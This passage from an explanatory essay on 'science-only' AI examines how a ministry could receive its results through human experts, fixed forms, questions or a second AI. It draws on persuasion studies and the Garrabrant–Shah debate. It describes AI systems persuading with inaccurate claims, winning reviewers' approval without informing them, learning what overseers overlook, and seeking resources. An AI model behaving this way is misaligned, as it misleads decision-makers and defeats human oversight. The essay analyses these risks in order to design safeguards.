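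When more people can ask questions, there are also more opportunities to pick a convenient answer. In one future that Buck and colleagues describe, groups with political aims use AI to produce "shadow" versions of IPCC reports from the same literature, and readers choose the version that suits them. An official log would at least show which questions someone had asked before getting the answer they quoted.

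### A second AI that knows the readers

A second AI could write up the science-only AI's results for each reader. Nakarmi and colleagues' water system already divides the work this way. One component produces a list of claims, with the evidence for each and a statement of what remains unknown. Another rewrites the list in the voice of a "caring neighbor" or a "city hall translator".

On a standard reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the neighbour persona's answers scored about 51, the city hall translator's about 41, and answers without a persona 36. More than half of the neighbour's answers expressed some emotion, while the researchers detected none in the city hall translator's. The raters found no significant difference in completeness. So the rewriting changed the tone and made the text easier to read without obviously losing content, although nobody tested whether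 residents made better decisions.

Both components used the same model, GPT-5.2, so the one that produced the claims had learned as much about people as the one that rewrote them. To keep knowledge of people out of the science, a ministry would have to use a science-only AI to produce the claims. An auditor could then trust the list of claims about as much as before. But the minister reads the rewritten text, and if the second AI tailored it to win her approval, a design that looked good to her would still be good only 15% of the time.

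Experiments on persuasion suggest that hiding facts about the minister from the second AI would do little to make it less persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 British adults who each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. Giving a model information about the person increased its effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point, while the average effect across all the set-ups was 9.4 points. Similarly, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that a neutral assistant with no information about the user was at least as persuasive as any tailored version, and that participants deferred to an AI over experts.

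The models in the British study were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, whether or not they were true. Telling the models to focus on information raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The false claims were probably a by-product, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use information.

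Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the kind of selection that the Arbital entry on explanation warns about. A program predicted how much each of at least twelve candidate replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy is modest, but it came from choosing among replies that a model had already written. An AI trained from the start to get its reports accepted could learn to write very different ones.

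Skilled people do not seem able to match these systems in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human competitors including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. AI changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

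The advantage depended on how much the AI could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached for eight hours with a tool built around the AI. A ministry could impose similar limits, or go further and replace the conversation with a half-page form. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

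Most people in these experiments were discussing political opinions, not reading technical results, and all the AI systems had learned from human writing. We can therefore infer little from the findings about how persuasive a science-only AI would be, but they are relevant to the second AI, which would be a language model much like these. Hackenburg and colleagues list the people who audit AI systems among those such a model might influence, which is another reason for auditors to read the raw result before anything the second AI has written.

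Auditors should then compare the second AI's text with the list of claims. A program can check that a listed claim supports every sentence, but a person has to judge whether the AI left out a claim the minister needed. Kong and colleagues warn that material written to publicize research can simplify results beyond what the evidence supports, and each new format adds to that risk.

### Comparing the four translators

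| Translator | Where the information about readers sits | Speed | How it tends to fail | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | In the experts' heads | Slow | They misunderstand the result or steer the decision | Compare their text with the raw result |
| Fixed format | In the choice of rows and headings | Slow to design, then fast | An unexpected finding has no row | Check every cell |
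| Readers' questions | In the readers' heads and, partly, in the log | Fast, but uses the readers' time | Nobody asks about the real danger | Question an identical copy |
| Second AI | Inside the second AI | Fast | It wins approval without informing anyone | Read the raw result first, then compare the text with the claims |

A ministry could combine these translators. The yearly risk for each embankment could go on a fixed form, which would deal with most results. A hydrologist could look through the findings that don't fit the form, and a second AI could draft an explanation of any that seemed important. The hydrologist would still be a bottleneck, but only for unusual findings. The ministry should also have someone read a random sample of the raw results behind ordinary forms, because a form that looks routine could leave out another finding like the drain.

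Cost may matter as much as design. The form and the second AI become cheaper per report as the number of reports grows, but the hydrologist does not. A ministry under pressure to save money will therefore be tempted to cut the hydrologist, who provides most of the independent audit.

### How acceptance leaks back to the science AI

Under any of these arrangements, the science-only AI still gets information about its readers if its engineers use the readers' verdicts to improve it. Suppose the transit machine receives a list of which of its 1,000 designs the reviewers approved. With the plain presentation they approve 18%, so each verdict carries about 0.68 bits of information. Only 0.21 of those bits concern whether the design is good, and the other 0.47 come from the reviewers' mistakes.

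The machine could learn nothing useful from random mistakes. But if the reviewers regularly overlooked crowded interchanges, 1,000 verdicts could carry up to 470 bits about what they overlook, as much as the answers to 470 yes-or-no questions. The machine would then have the beginnings of a human model, although its training data contained only transit designs and a tick or cross for each.

Engineers can cause a similar problem without showing the machine any verdicts. If they try several versions and keep the one with the highest approval rate, they will prefer a version whose designs happen to hide their flaws. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this selection between versions was relatively weak, but it becomes stronger as engineers try more versions and compare them more often.

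Readers' questions can also reveal information. If ministry staff keep asking for the cost per house near the school, a capable system could infer which arguments persuade the minister. Hiding facts is therefore a weaker defence against a system that is good at inferring them from small clues.

The ministry could prevent most of this leakage by letting results flow only one way. The engineers would train the science-only AI on outcomes in the world, such as later river levels, and use readers' reactions only to correct the translator. Staff could still request new calculations, but only from a fixed menu, and the engineers would delete the requests before the next round of training. Prover–verifier games can also reduce leakage, because a weaker program replaces human judges during training.

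The one-way rule is easiest to follow when outcomes are plentiful. An AI that forecasts tomorrow's river level can be corrected every day, but one that estimates the chance of a 1 in 40 flood might wait decades for a useful correction. Its engineers will be tempted to replace the missing outcomes with experts' opinions of its reports. That would bring in human judgement where an independent audit is hardest to replace.

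### Overseeing the reasoning

Avoiding leakage also means giving up a way of making the AI safer, a central issue in Garrabrant's 2021 debate with Rohin Shah. People can reward an AI only for its results, or they can also examine how it reached them and correct its reasoning. Shah thought that correcting the reasoning could make AI much safer. But the corrections also give the AI information about the people making them, which Shah said he had not appreciated before the conversation.

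Shah guessed that for an AI doing physics, feedback on its reasoning might give it ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made the number up. For an AI working in sales, which would learn a lot about people anyway, he thought the increase might be only 1%.

An AI that gets no feedback on its reasoning has to find its own methods, through something like evolution. Garrabrant accepted that those methods might be alien and hard for people to understand, but he was more worried about being unable to oversee an AI that models people. He thought inspectors might learn, with twenty years of work, to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans. He saw no hope that they could tell an honest use of a human model from a manipulative one.

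Shah thought oversight was far more likely to succeed than a plan based on science-only AI. He granted that a science-only AI might be less risky while it was only somewhat more capable than people. But he thought a vastly more capable one with goals of its own might seek more resources and quickly learn about the humans who controlled them. Garrabrant was unsure which approach was riskier. He wanted researchers to study both because their dangers were different and neither satisfied him.

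*Human-AI Complementarity*, which Shah later co-wrote with Bridgers, Jain and others, argues for combining human and AI judgement to oversee AI systems. That approach accepts human models and tries to improve the checking, so it suits the second AI better than the science-only one.

A ministry could get some oversight of the flood AI's reasoning while leaking very little about how the experts judge it. The experts would inspect a frozen copy of the AI and tell its engineers only whether they accepted it. If they rejected ten versions and accepted the eleventh, their choice would reveal at most about 3.5 bits of information, whereas a thousand verdicts on separate reports could reveal hundreds. But engineers who heard only "rejected" would have little idea what to fix, and every explanation the experts added would leak more about how they judge into the next version.
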